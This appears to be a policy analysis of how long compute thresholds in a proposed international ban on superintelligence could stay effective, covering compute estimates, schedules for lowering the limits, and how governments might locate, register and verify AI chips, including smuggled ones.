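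Here hardware does matter, because each year's cards are faster, so g becomes the yearly gain in algorithms times the yearly gain in hardware. With F at 10^27, the card is about 300,000 times too slow at the start. If algorithms improve 3× a year and hardware 1.5×, a new card is fast enough after 8.5 years, or a little over 9 if hardware improves only 1.3×. At the rates MIRI assumed under a treaty, 1.5× for algorithms and 1.06× for hardware, it takes 27 years.

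At recent rates, a gaming card becomes sufficient about two years after the 10^24 limit fails, compared with ten years at the treaty rates. If recent rates continued, governments that waited for the training limit to fail before worrying about home computers would have very little time.

These estimates are probably a bit too short. Gaming cards have lately improved by only about 8% a year, and at that rate the 8.5-year estimate becomes 11 years. The formula also doesn't account for a card's small memory.

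There is some basis for assuming that the run lasts one year. Epoch AI estimates the longest sensible training time by weighing a longer run against the chance to start later with better chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve by a factor of g each year, the run that achieves the most by a given date lasts 1/ln(g) years. That is eight months at recent rates and just over two years at the slower treaty rates, when there is less to gain from waiting.

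### How much compute a superintelligence would need

F is the least certain input. The law sets K, and researchers can roughly measure g every year, but nobody can measure F until somebody trains a superintelligence, which is too late to help the enforcer. A tenfold error in F changes the duration by about 2 years if g is 3× a year, 6 years if it is 1.5× and 24 years if it is 1.1×.

Existing models give a lower bound on F. Grok 4, the largest known training run, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and didn't produce a superintelligence. But xAI trained it with 2025 methods, and F is defined for today's. If algorithms have improved 3× a year since, a model like it would now take about 10^26 FLOP. So F is at least roughly 10^26, provided xAI used the best methods of its time. Larger runs may have raised this bound, but outsiders can't tell. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity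 train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question on whether anyone will pass 10^27 FLOP by June 2027, notes that developers often don't disclose exact figures.

A run of 10^27 FLOP is feasible. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. GPT-4 took more than 10^25 FLOP, so this one site could do 10^27 FLOP in two weeks and over 2 × 10^28 in a year. Anyone who expects superintelligence by 2028 is in effect assuming that F is at most about 10^28 or 10^29.

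Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) assumes a figure in this range, 10^28 FLOP, for training an AI able to do all the research at an AI company. That is a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the biggest lab could manage by 2030. The figure is a convenient assumption for what Forethought calls a toy calculation, so it isn't independent evidence. If F is 10^28, the MIRI limit would last 8 years at 3× a year and 23 years at 1.5×.

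An AI that can do AI research isn't yet a superintelligence, but it might be able to build one by improving its own software, so a cautious enforcer might want F to refer to that AI instead. How much this matters depends on how many copies the developer can run. Forethought imagines a company with enough chips to run a million copies, each doing about as much computation as a human brain, whereas sixteen H100s would run about sixteen.

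#### Evidence from the brain

The other main source of estimates is the human brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, consulted more than 30 experts and tried several methods. The one he trusts most is based on counting signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses (connections between neurons), and each neuron fires roughly 0.1 to 1 times a second, so about 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. The compute needed to model when neurons fire falls within the same range, and he thinks the compute needed for learning plausibly does too.

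He concludes that 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of one H100, is more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. He sees less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21. Another of his methods scales up neural networks that imitate the retina to the whole brain, which gives an estimate of 10^16 to 10^20. He treats this as weak evidence that his main range is too low.

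These figures are for running a brain-like system, while F is about training one. Forethought converts between them by multiplying 10^15 FLOP per second by 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds. By this estimate, learning everything a person learns by age 30 takes about 10^24 FLOP, which is also MIRI's training limit. Carlsmith's main range would give 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

The figure of 10^24 is not an estimate of F. F could be higher because nobody knows how to train an AI as efficiently as a child learns, and a child starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, while a developer usually starts with random numbers. A superintelligence would also have to be more capable than a human. But F could be lower, since the brain doesn't necessarily use the least computation that would work. Carlsmith compares his project to studying an old bridge to see how many bricks would be enough for a new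 one, and a better engineer might need fewer.

The brain does show that F could fall a very long way. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues that a retail gaming card is probably enough to run a human-level AI at human speed. It also points out that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about ten million times lower when estimated from brains. If *Foom & Doom 1* is right that a different kind of AI will need "frighteningly little training compute", F is already far below what current models suggest.

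Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, reached a much higher estimate by combining a brain estimate of 10^16 FLOP per second with scaling laws from machine learning. According to the wiki page *GPT-3*, she got H × 10^30 FLOP for a human-level AI, where H reflects how long the AI must wait to learn how well it did. Her work dates from around 2020. Six years of progress at 3× a year would lower the estimate to about 10^27 FLOP if H is 1, and about 10^30 if H is 1,000. These are the two main values in the table above, and the gap between them comes entirely from H, a poorly known property of the task.

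There is less reason to plan for an F above 10^30 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that a training run on modern chips can use at most 3 × 10^30 FLOP, because the steps of training have to follow one another and each takes some time. If F were higher than that, nobody could train a superintelligence with today's methods at any price, and there would be little need for a compute limit yet.

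An enforcer should probably plan around 10^27 and check that the ban would survive 10^26. An enforcer who guesses too high would discover the error too late, which is worse than the unnecessary restrictions that come from guessing too low.

### If F is already close to the limit

When F is close to K, the limit fails soon even if progress is very slow. If F were 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times MIRI's limit, the limit would hold for one year if progress were 3× a year and less than three years if it were 1.5×. If F were below 10^24 FLOP, the formula would give a negative number, meaning the limit had failed before anyone signed the treaty.

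F could be this low without any new kind of AI, because a developer could start from an existing model. Suppose 10^24 FLOP of further training could turn an existing open-weight model into a superintelligence. MIRI's lower limit for post-training, 10^23 FLOP, would then apply, and it would last about two years at the historical rate and under six at 1.5×. This becomes more likely the stronger the public models are when a ban begins.

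### How far the requirement could fall

The formula has the compute needed shrinking forever, which can't be right. At 3× a year, a requirement of 10^27 FLOP would shrink to a single operation in 57 years. Algorithmic progress has to stop at some point, and if it stops before the compute needed falls to the limit, the limit never fails.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that better software could add about 12 orders of magnitude of effective compute, equivalent to having a trillion times more chips. The calculation starts with a future model trained on 10^29 FLOP. If each operation were as useful as one in the brain, the model would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a human, which accounts for 5 of the 12 orders of magnitude.

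The rest comes from ways to improve on human learning. A brain has around 10^14 synapses but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, which is far too little data for its size by the standards of machine learning. Forethought guesses that fixing this would give a gain of 10× to 100,000×. It also guesses 3× to 300× from better teaching material, 3× to 100× from escaping the physical constraints on neurons, and smaller factors from things like better coordination between minds. Multiplying these guesses gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude, but Forethought lowers the top of the range to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. This brings the total to between 9 and 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

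*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* is the original source of the guesses about human learning. In the paper's LessWrong discussion, an author says the guesses came from interviewing people and asking others to review the results. The author calls the guesses "especially speculative" and agrees that the true uncertainty is much wider than the published range.

The 12 orders of magnitude, even if right, describe how much more capable an AI could become on the same compute. A ban's duration depends instead on how far the compute needed for the same capability could fall, and the figure doesn't imply that F could fall a trillionfold. A trillionth of 10^27 FLOP is 10^15 FLOP, which an H100 can perform in about a second and which is implausibly little for training a superintelligence. Forethought says in a footnote that the limits on this reduction in compute could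 be much smaller, but doesn't estimate them.

The limit can hold permanently only if it is below the floor. Suppose F starts at 10^27 and falls at 3× a year. If F can't go below 10^25, it reaches that floor in about four years, and a limit of 10^24 holds permanently. If the floor is 10^23, the same limit fails after about six years, just as it would with no floor. The brain is a reason to expect a floor for human-level AI at or below 10^24. A superintelligence may need more, but it would be reckless to set a limit on the assumption that it does.

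A floor on F would do more to keep home computers from being able to train a superintelligence. If F can't fall below 10^24, a gaming card has to become over 300 times faster before it can train one in a year, however good the algorithms are. That would take 14 years if hardware improves 1.5× a year, instead of the 8.5 calculated above, and a century at the treaty rate of 6% a year.

Hardware efficiency also has limits. Forethought cites an estimate that today's chip technology can become about 200 times more energy-efficient. A gaming card that much faster would do 6 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, still slightly short of 10^24. A different technology could go much further, with the next barrier being Landauer's limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. Assuming about ten erasures per operation at 8-bit precision, Forethought gets a maximum of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, about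 three million times better than today. At that efficiency, a 500-watt card could do 5 × 10^29 FLOP in a year, enough for F = 10^27 with no algorithmic progress. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might be even more efficient.

If energy efficiency keeps improving by about 30% a year, it will reach the ceiling for today's technology in 20 years and Landauer's limit in 57. By then, algorithmic progress would have made a fixed compute limit useless, unless governments had slowed that progress. Forethought also estimates that the sunlight reaching Earth could power 300,000 times as much computing capacity, but a ban would stop construction long before it reached that physical limit.

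### Published estimates compared

Published estimates of how long compute restrictions could work differ by more than a factor of ten. Rearranging the formula shows how low g would have to stay for each estimate to be right. A limit lasts t years only if g stays below (F/K)^(1/t). The table assumes that F is 10^27 for superintelligence and that a laptop is equal to the gaming card above.

| Estimate | What it refers to | Combined yearly progress that fits it |
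|---|---|---|
| 10 to 15 years | A model better than today's best, trained on hardware 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as a laptop | 1.4× to 2.1× |
| 100 years or more | Superintelligence trained on a laptop | At most 1.14× |
| 15 to 30 years | What restricting the supply of compute could gain | 1.3× to 1.6× |
| "Decades", taken here as 30 years | How long MIRI wants a halt to be able to last | At most 1.26× |

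The estimates in the first two rows come from the same 2026 discussion on LessWrong. Adam Scholl wrote that it is probably possible in principle to train superintelligence on a laptop. He favoured banning AI data centers, which he thought could gain years or perhaps decades, but he expected that preventing superintelligence for centuries would require much more intrusive controls. Habryka replied that training superintelligence on a laptop was more than a hundred years away. A third participant thought that was far too optimistic, and expected that within 10 to 15 years people would be able to train better models than those of 2026 on hardware that barely counted as a data center.

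The estimates address different questions. The figure of 10 to 15 years is for matching current models on much more hardware than a laptop, and it makes some allowance for breakthroughs. It is a little generous, since at recent rates of improvement, a thousand gaming cards could repeat Grok 4's training in a year-long run starting three or four years from now.

Habryka's figure of a hundred years depends on governments deciding to stop progress in chips and algorithms when it becomes dangerous. He accepted that the limit would hold for about 10 to 15 years if algorithms kept improving at their present speed. The disagreement is therefore over whether societies would stop the progress and keep it stopped. Habryka himself expects that in most cases the rules and the stigma behind them would eventually break down. A 100-year limit also leaves hardly any room for error, since if hardware improved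 by 6% a year, algorithms could improve by only 7% a year.

In the same discussion, Tarleton also distinguished between people being able to train superintelligence on a single PC after someone else has done expensive experiments to find out how, and being able to do it without those experiments. A ban on large training runs could delay the first for a long time but would do little about the second. The constant g in the formula does not distinguish between the two cases.

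The commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement who favoured restricting the supply of chips but not research on algorithms estimated that a limit would hold for 15 to 30 years. With F at 10^27 and K at 10^24, this requires the shortage of chips to slow algorithmic progress to between 1.3× and 1.6× a year, which is possible if most progress depends on large experiments. The estimate is much easier to defend if F is 10^30, because the limit would then last that long even if algorithms improved 1.6× to 2.5× a year.

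MIRI gives "decades" as a goal for the pause, not a forecast. Scher and colleagues think five years might not be long enough to make superintelligence safe, so they want an agreement that can continue for as long as the work takes. They concede this may not be practical, because a secret project or a country outside the treaty could end the pause early. If progress is 1.5× a year, as MIRI assumes, their training limit couldn't last for decades unchanged. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would hold for 30 years only if F were at least 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

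## Lowering the limits year by year

Governments don't have to leave a limit where it started. If they cut it as fast as algorithms improve, the best new model that anyone can legally train stays about as capable as it was on the ban's first day. With a starting limit K₀ and efficiency growing by a factor of g each year, the limit after t years is:

K = K₀ / g^t

Governments can lower the training limit just by changing a number in the law, but they have to lower the cluster limit too. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* assumes fast 8-bit arithmetic and estimates that a training run of 10^24 FLOP would take 730 days on 16 H100s, long enough that somebody might notice. If governments cut the training limit to a third each year but left the cluster limit alone, then after three cuts an unregistered cluster of that size could pass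 the training limit in 27 days. If they also cut the cluster limit to a third each year, it would eventually reach ordinary consumer computers, as Scher and colleagues warn.

### From sixteen H100s to one gaming card

A fast gaming card performs about 200 trillion FLOP per second, so 79 of them equal 16 H100s. The table shows how many years it would take for a cluster limit that starts at 16 H100-equivalents to fall to each size.

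| Algorithmic progress per year | 8 H100s | One H100 | One fast gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| 3× | 0.6 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 1.5× | 1.7 | 7 | 11 |
| 1.1× | 7 | 29 | 46 |

The first column is included because Scher and colleagues mention 8 H100-equivalents as a possible later limit. Algorithmic progress of 3× a year would cancel that cut in under eight months.

Cheaper hardware puts more devices above the limit but doesn't change the limit itself, which is a number of operations per second. The table assumes a gaming card that never gets faster. If new cards improve by 8% a year, as they have lately, a new card exceeds the limit after 9 years instead of 11 when algorithms improve 1.5× a year, and after 25 years instead of 46 when algorithms improve 1.1× a year. Hardware therefore affects the schedule more when a ban is better at stopping research.

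All these dates show when a card's owner would have to register it, which could be long before the card can train a superintelligence, because the starting limit includes a safety margin of unknown size. Suppose a superintelligence would take 10^27 FLOP to train with today's methods, and new gaming cards keep improving by 8% a year. A new card running at half speed could first train one within a year in about year 11 if algorithms improve 3× a year, or year 26 if they improve 1.5×. Under the schedule, owners would have to register new cards from year 4 or year 9, respectively. If governments knew the margin, they could lower the limit more slowly, and households could go longer without having to register their cards. MIRI calls its own starting limit a gamble, and compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake hard.

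How fast to lower the limits also depends on the ban's purpose. Someone worried about job losses might want no new model ever to beat the ones that existed before the ban, which would require lowering the limits as fast as algorithms improve. MIRI aims to prevent superintelligence and other unacceptably dangerous AI, which is hopefully some way beyond the best existing models. If so, the limits could fall somewhat more slowly than algorithms improve, but MIRI doesn't recommend relying on that margin.

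### Who would have to register

The MIRI draft counts any chips that someone could repurpose for AI, so an office full of gaming PCs could exceed the limit even if nobody there has ever trained a model. The groups below are a rough guide to who would own enough hardware at each stage.

| Year at 3× | Year at 1.5× | Limit in H100s | Limit in fast gaming cards | Newly covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
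| 0 | 0 | 16 | 79 | Cloud firms, universities' shared clusters, large film studios |
| 1 | 2.7 | 5 | 26 | Research groups with a single AI server, smaller studios, gaming cafés |
| 2 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 9 | Small businesses such as design offices |
| 3 | 8.1 | 0.6 | 3 | Anyone with one H100, enthusiasts with several cards |
| 4 | 10.8 | 0.2 | 1 | Households with a fast gaming PC |

Cloud firms and universities could cope with lower limits. Scher and colleagues propose moving small clusters into larger data centers and letting the owners use them remotely, as many organizations already do with rented chips. This suits a university much better than someone who bought a graphics card to play games, and policing computers in people's homes is a different kind of problem.

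Smaller clusters are also harder for inspectors to find. Scher and colleagues think sites with 10,000 chips are probably fairly easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. MIRI concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor even the starting limit of 16 H100s. Every later cut adds owners who are harder to find, and takes time to carry out. The draft gives governments 120 days to locate and register their clusters. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls by 30% in those 120 days.

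People would also start breaking the rules by accident. MIRI set the level at which training needs approval at 10^22 FLOP, high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by mistake. A fast gaming card running at half speed would take about three years to reach it. If the level were cut by a factor of three each year, it would fall to 10^20 FLOP in a little over four years, and the same card would pass it in 12 days.

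### Who decides, and how often

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) proposes a much higher limit than MIRI's and also caps how fast AI systems may run. A separate draft treaty for a global compute cap starts from the same 10^24 FLOP limit as MIRI's. All three proposals let an official body change the limits, but none sets a timetable for cutting them.

| Proposal | Starting training limit | Who changes it | On what evidence | Regular review |
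|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | A technical body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes | Tests of newly trained legal models | Every three years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | An international agency, in discussion with member states | Better algorithms to lower it, strong safety guarantees to raise it | None specified |
| Draft treaty for a global compute cap | 10^24 FLOP | Member states, and later an international agency | Algorithmic progress, including new prompting techniques | At least once a year |

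Three years between reviews is too long if algorithms improve 3× a year, because the compute needed to reach a given capability would fall 27-fold in that time. Scher and colleagues accept that the interval may have to be shorter. Their draft allows emergency cuts to the limit between reviews, but the old limit returns after thirty days if either the United States or China objects.

Scher and colleagues regard the need for consensus as a strength, since one government under short-term pressure can't loosen the limits by itself. But as algorithms improve, a fixed limit permits increasingly capable AI, so a government that wanted a weaker ban could get one by refusing to agree to any change. It would be safer to make the cuts automatic, at a rate based on the latest measurements, and require both governments to agree before stopping a cut. If the rate were too high, though, the limits would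 cover households unnecessarily.

Aguirre's higher limits would delay that problem. He would apply stricter checks to clusters that can perform 10^18 FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100s. If that threshold were divided by 3 each year, it would fall to the level of a gaming card in nearly eight years instead of four. Dividing it by 1.5 each year would take 21 years instead of 11. The higher limits gain this time entirely by reducing the safety margin. Aguirre expects compute caps to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper, and perhaps irrelevant as algorithms improve, but he thinks the time gained would still be valuable.

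*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for at least 20 years. Lowering compute limits couldn't achieve that alone. A limit of 16 H100s, cut by 3× a year, would fall to under 5 million FLOP per second after 20 years, about the speed of a PC from the early 1990s. Even at 1.5× a year, it would fall to about 5 trillion, which a good phone can reach. The plan also includes rules that don't depend on counting FLOP, such as forbidding AIs from improving other AIs. One reader still thought its main weakness was that monitoring large data centers doesn't easily stop algorithmic progress. In a policy brief, ControlAI also proposes a regulator that would issue three tiers of licenses to developers and operators of models above certain compute thresholds if they meet safety requirements.

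Some lawmakers have written compute thresholds that rise over time, while a ban would need them to fall. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, written in late 2024, describes how California's vetoed AI bill SB 1047 first applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A later version also required the training to have cost over $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, $100 million buys more FLOP, so the threshold would rise every year. That made sense for a law meant to spare startups. A ban would face the same pressure to spare businesses, because each cut to the limit would give more of them a reason to lobby against the next one.

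### What a FLOP count misses

Lowering the limit on schedule keeps capability constant only if the official count includes everything that makes a model capable. Post-training is the easiest part to include. The MIRI draft has a separate limit for it, which would also have to fall every year.

Distillation is harder to restrict with a compute limit. A developer has a large model write answers and trains a smaller one to imitate them, so the smaller model gets some of the benefit of the larger one's training. The MIRI draft defines a training run as computation that adjusts a model's parameters, so a new model trained with 9 × 10^23 FLOP would be under the limit even if it learned from a model trained with a hundred times as much. Inspectors could still stop the run, because the draft's list of approved techniques also covers ways of generating data.

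Aguirre would count the large model's training as well. His method traces every computation that could have affected a model's output, including data preparation, and adds them up. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so a model distilled from it would exceed MIRI's limit before its own training began. The tracing stops wherever a human has made a significant change to the material, and failed training attempts that a human discards don't count. Both exceptions are reasonable, but applying them takes judgment, and a developer could abuse them. It is also hard to see how an inspector would trace text from the internet, where a lot of the writing now comes from AI.

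A limit on training compute does not restrict long inference at all. Hyperdimensional points out that OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, probably wouldn't have fallen under SB 1047, although the bill was meant to regulate the next generation of leading models. Aguirre proposes to address this by capping the speed at which an AI system may run at 10^20 FLOP per second. That is about 100,000 H100s, so the cap would restrict only the largest companies. But sixteen H100s at half speed can use 2 × 10^22 FLOP on a single problem in a month, twice what the MIRI draft lets anyone use for training without approval.

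### Could capability tests replace the count?

MIRI would rather limit capabilities directly, but testers can examine a model only once it exists, and by then a dangerous one might be impossible to contain. Testers may also fail to get a model's best performance out of it, and benchmark results may be a poor guide to what the model can do elsewhere.

Disputes over capability thresholds would also be harder to settle. *Beyond the Threshold* points out that a training run either used 10^26 FLOP or it didn't, while capability thresholds depend on contested benchmarks. AI companies already publish such thresholds, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola et al., 2026) found that they differ so much that outsiders struggle to check whether a company has crossed one. The paper proposes basing the threshold for AI that automates AI research on the observed rate of AI progress.

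The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* explains that judging each model by its risk would give companies a reason to choose a safer algorithm even if it needed ten times the compute, a choice that a FLOP limit would penalize. But risk assessments are subjective, so this approach depends more on governments being competent and honest. Two rival governments would have trouble trusting each other's assessments.

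Tests can still help decide the next limit. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a compute threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and having a way to update the threshold. Under the MIRI draft, the technical body may test any model from a declared training run to find out how much capability a given number of FLOP now produces.

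A flaw in this arrangement is that supervised runs are limited to approved techniques, so the technical body will learn little from the resulting models about what a secret project has discovered. It would learn more by testing forbidden ideas itself, under guard and at small scale. Some of these ideas could come through the secure channels that the draft asks governments to set up for reporting accidental discoveries. Forecasting should also get easier if the ban works. MIRI says that scaling laws can't predict the field's progress now because algorithms and data keep changing, but that they might give solid predictions once both had nearly stopped changing.

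### Signs that a limit is too high or too low

A limit is too high if new models trained just under it start to match older ones that took ten times as much compute, because efficiency has then improved tenfold without a matching cut in the limit. Another sign would be that small models nobody had to declare begin to do useful AI research. MIRI singles this out because a ban on research would be harder to verify once many people had such models. If an old model suddenly does much better because of a new prompting method, lowering the training limit won't help, and governments would have to restrict how people use the model.

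If a limit is too low, the signs would mostly appear among people who aren't trying to build general AI. Most newly registered owners might never train anything, or inspectors might spend their time on hobbyists who crossed a line by accident. Useful specialized models could become illegal. According to Aguirre, DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, took roughly 10^20 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the compute used for GPT-4. Cutting the limits by 3× a year would bring a model like it under supervision after four years and ban it after a little over eight. The MIRI draft allows exemptions for things like medical technology and self-driving cars, and granting more of them is safer than raising the limit for everyone.

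A few years of unremarkable test results would be weak evidence that a limit is too low, because the tests cover only models that people declare.

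## Finding, monitoring or destroying existing AI chips

Limits on training and cluster size restrain only people whose chips inspectors know about. Millions of AI chips will already be running when a ban begins, and anyone who hides enough of them can ignore the limits, however fast governments lower them. Governments therefore have to start by finding and counting existing chips, then decide whether owners may keep using them under supervision, must switch them off, or must let inspectors destroy them.

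### How many chips exist and who owns them

By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips with the computing capacity of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some weren't running yet. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation, and if it takes six, about 12 million. The stock tripled during 2025, and Epoch's spending figures suggest that it will double or triple again in 2026, reaching between 40 and 60 million by the end of the year.

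These numbers come from company accounts and analysts' estimates, and Epoch AI warns in *AI Chip Sales* that most could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Epoch compares chips by their speed at 8-bit precision instead of 16-bit, which usually makes little difference. It counts only chips from the five largest designers and doesn't subtract those that owners have retired.

Ownership is very concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter, mostly chips it designed itself. Chinese companies had just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which leaves out smuggled chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, so a government would find most of the hardware by dealing with a few cloud companies.

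Much less is publicly known about where the chips are, because a company based in one country often builds data centers in others. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* puts 77.6% of capacity in the United States and 10.8% in China, but it covers only the 482 clusters whose location and performance are known, which excludes any secret clusters.

### Smuggled chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had still brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The 660,000 is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

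Epoch got this figure by combining two estimates. The first starts from indictments and news reports of chips that left the legal supply chain, which add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced this total to allow for false allegations and failed deliveries, then raised it, assuming investigators had detected only about a quarter of the smuggling. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by how much each seems to sell. The two estimates, 530,000 and 700,000, are fairly close, but both depend on guesses about what investigators and reporters missed.

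Public records can expose some of this trade. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. C4ADS (2026), an organization that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records to identify 56 restricted Nvidia chips that universities and research institutions had bought. That is a tiny number, but such records can lead investigators to individual buyers.

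Selling smuggled AI chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise them fairly openly. The Chinese government could probably find most of the chips if it wanted to, but American officials would have to believe that it had really tried.

### How long hidden chips stay dangerous

Scher and colleagues argue that the risk from unmonitored chips depends on their absolute number, so old chips would still matter after new ones outnumber them. If the stock triples every year, the chips sold by the end of 2025 will make up less than 4% of it three years later, and some people think a ban could therefore ignore them. But a hidden cluster does the same number of operations per second whether the rest of the world has ten million chips or a billion.

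The table shows how long hidden chips would need to reach MIRI's training limit and 10^27 FLOP, the cautious planning figure for a superintelligence. It assumes the chips run at half speed and can all work on one model.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Roughly equal to | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | MIRI's cluster limit | 4 years | 4,000 years |
| 1,000 | One small data center | 23 days | 64 years |
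| 30,000 | 1.5% of China's chips in 2025 | 19 hours | 2 years |
| 200,000 | 1.5% of the five biggest American owners' chips | 3 hours | 4 months |
| 660,000 | All chips smuggled to China by 2025 | Under an hour | 5 weeks |

Finding 98.5% of a country's AI chips would constrain some countries much more than others. China would need about two years to perform 10^27 FLOP on the remaining 1.5% of its 2025 chips, while the United States could do so in a few months on its own.

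Hidden chips eventually break, and a secret project would have trouble replacing them. Epoch AI thinks an AI chip typically lasts between three and six years, but the lifespan is disputed. Companies have a reason to retire working chips once newer ones do the same job more cheaply. A secret project couldn't buy newer ones, so it would keep its old chips for as long as they worked.

If chips fail at a constant rate and last six years on average, half of a hidden stock fails within about four years and 90% within about fourteen. If they last three years on average, the stock shrinks twice as fast. But better algorithms get more out of the chips that still work. At MIRI's assumed rate of 1.5× a year, algorithmic efficiency doubles every 1.7 years, so the stock becomes more dangerous even as it shrinks. It becomes less dangerous only if the ban holds algorithmic progress below about 1.2× a year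 for chips that last six years, or 1.4× for chips that last three.

Suppose a group hides 1,000 H100s, and training a superintelligence with today's algorithms takes 10^27 FLOP, which would keep those chips busy for 64 years. If algorithms became 1.5× more efficient each year and no chips failed, the group could train a superintelligence in a year-long run after about ten years. With an average chip life of six years, the group would have to wait about seventeen years, and some 55 chips would be left. With an average life of three years, the chips would all wear out first. If algorithms became 3× more efficient each year, an average life of six years would delay the group only from about four years to about four and a half. Governments can wait for small hidden stocks to wear out only if they have also slowed research a great deal.

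### MIRI's procedure for finding chips

An appendix to the MIRI draft explains how governments could find AI chips, starting with the largest clusters, which are the most dangerous and the easiest to see. Scher and colleagues expect that starting there would bring most chips under monitoring quickly, though most clusters would take much longer to find.

| Clusters larger than | Target date | Methods that work best at this size |
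|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Day 1 | Satellite images, power data, sales records |
| 1,000 H100s | Day 10 | Sales records, interviews with builders and technicians |
| 100 H100s | Day 100 | Declarations, inspections, monitoring of the black market |
| 16 H100s | Year 2 | Declarations, payments to owners, sting operations |

On the first day, everyone with a cluster above the limit would have to declare it. Inspectors would go straight to the biggest data centers to stop anyone from removing chips, with aerial surveillance for suspicious activity. Ideally, governments would already have spent months tracking clusters of more than 1,000 H100s and building places to put chips that have to move.

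Authorities would check the declarations against several years of sales records from chip designers, server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, and their distributors. A company that bought 5,000 chips and declared 3,000 would have to explain the difference. A similar gap has already appeared at Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore. Epoch cites a report that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and nobody has proved where the other 50,000 went. Sales records can also be false. For example, American prosecutors have accused Supermicro employees of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company.

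Electricity use can reveal large sites but not small ones. An H100 draws 700 watts, and the rest of the data center roughly doubles that. A site with 10,000 H100s therefore needs about 14 megawatts, and its substation and waste heat are visible from above. Burying the power lines wouldn't hide a large site well, because satellites could see the digging. Scher and colleagues would also inspect places with a legitimate need for a lot of power, such as aluminium smelters, in case one has been converted into a data center. Sixteen H100s, however, need only about 22 kilowatts, which wouldn't look unusual in an office building.

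To find small clusters, authorities would rely mostly on information from people. They could interview cooling technicians and hardware dealers, pose as buyers of illegal chips, and pay owners to come forward. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as more useful to foreign governments than to domestic ones. A domestic agency can demand records and search buildings, while a foreign one may have no other way to learn about a state project. Foreign agencies also can't easily run sting operations, because that would violate the other country's sovereignty.

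The draft treaty requires governments to find and register every cluster above the limit within 120 days, but the appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 H100s. The appendix's deadline is more realistic, and governments that signed the current text would probably break it in the first year. The treaty should set staged deadlines for inspections but keep the duty to declare everything at once. Otherwise, owners of small clusters would have two years to hide them legally.

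### Moving chips and checking what they run

Large data centers could mostly stay where they are, with added security and monitoring. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 H100s would move to larger sites. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days, listing serial numbers where possible, and would give at least 14 days' notice before moving any chip. The draft also suggests that inspectors be able to reach every site from an international airport within 12 hours.

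After locating a chip, inspectors still have to find out what it is doing. The permitted use is mostly inference on existing models, and the main forbidden use is large-scale training. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, because training with 2025 methods requires chips to exchange far more data than inference does. Covenant-72B was trained over ordinary internet connections, which showed that slow cables alone are a weak safeguard.

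Rerunning the work is a stronger check. The operator declares what the chips did, devices on the network cables record the data going in and out, and inspectors repeat a random sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. The sample can be small. If 1% of the work is forbidden training under a false description, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of including some of it. But the recording has to be complete, or the operator could leave out the forbidden work.

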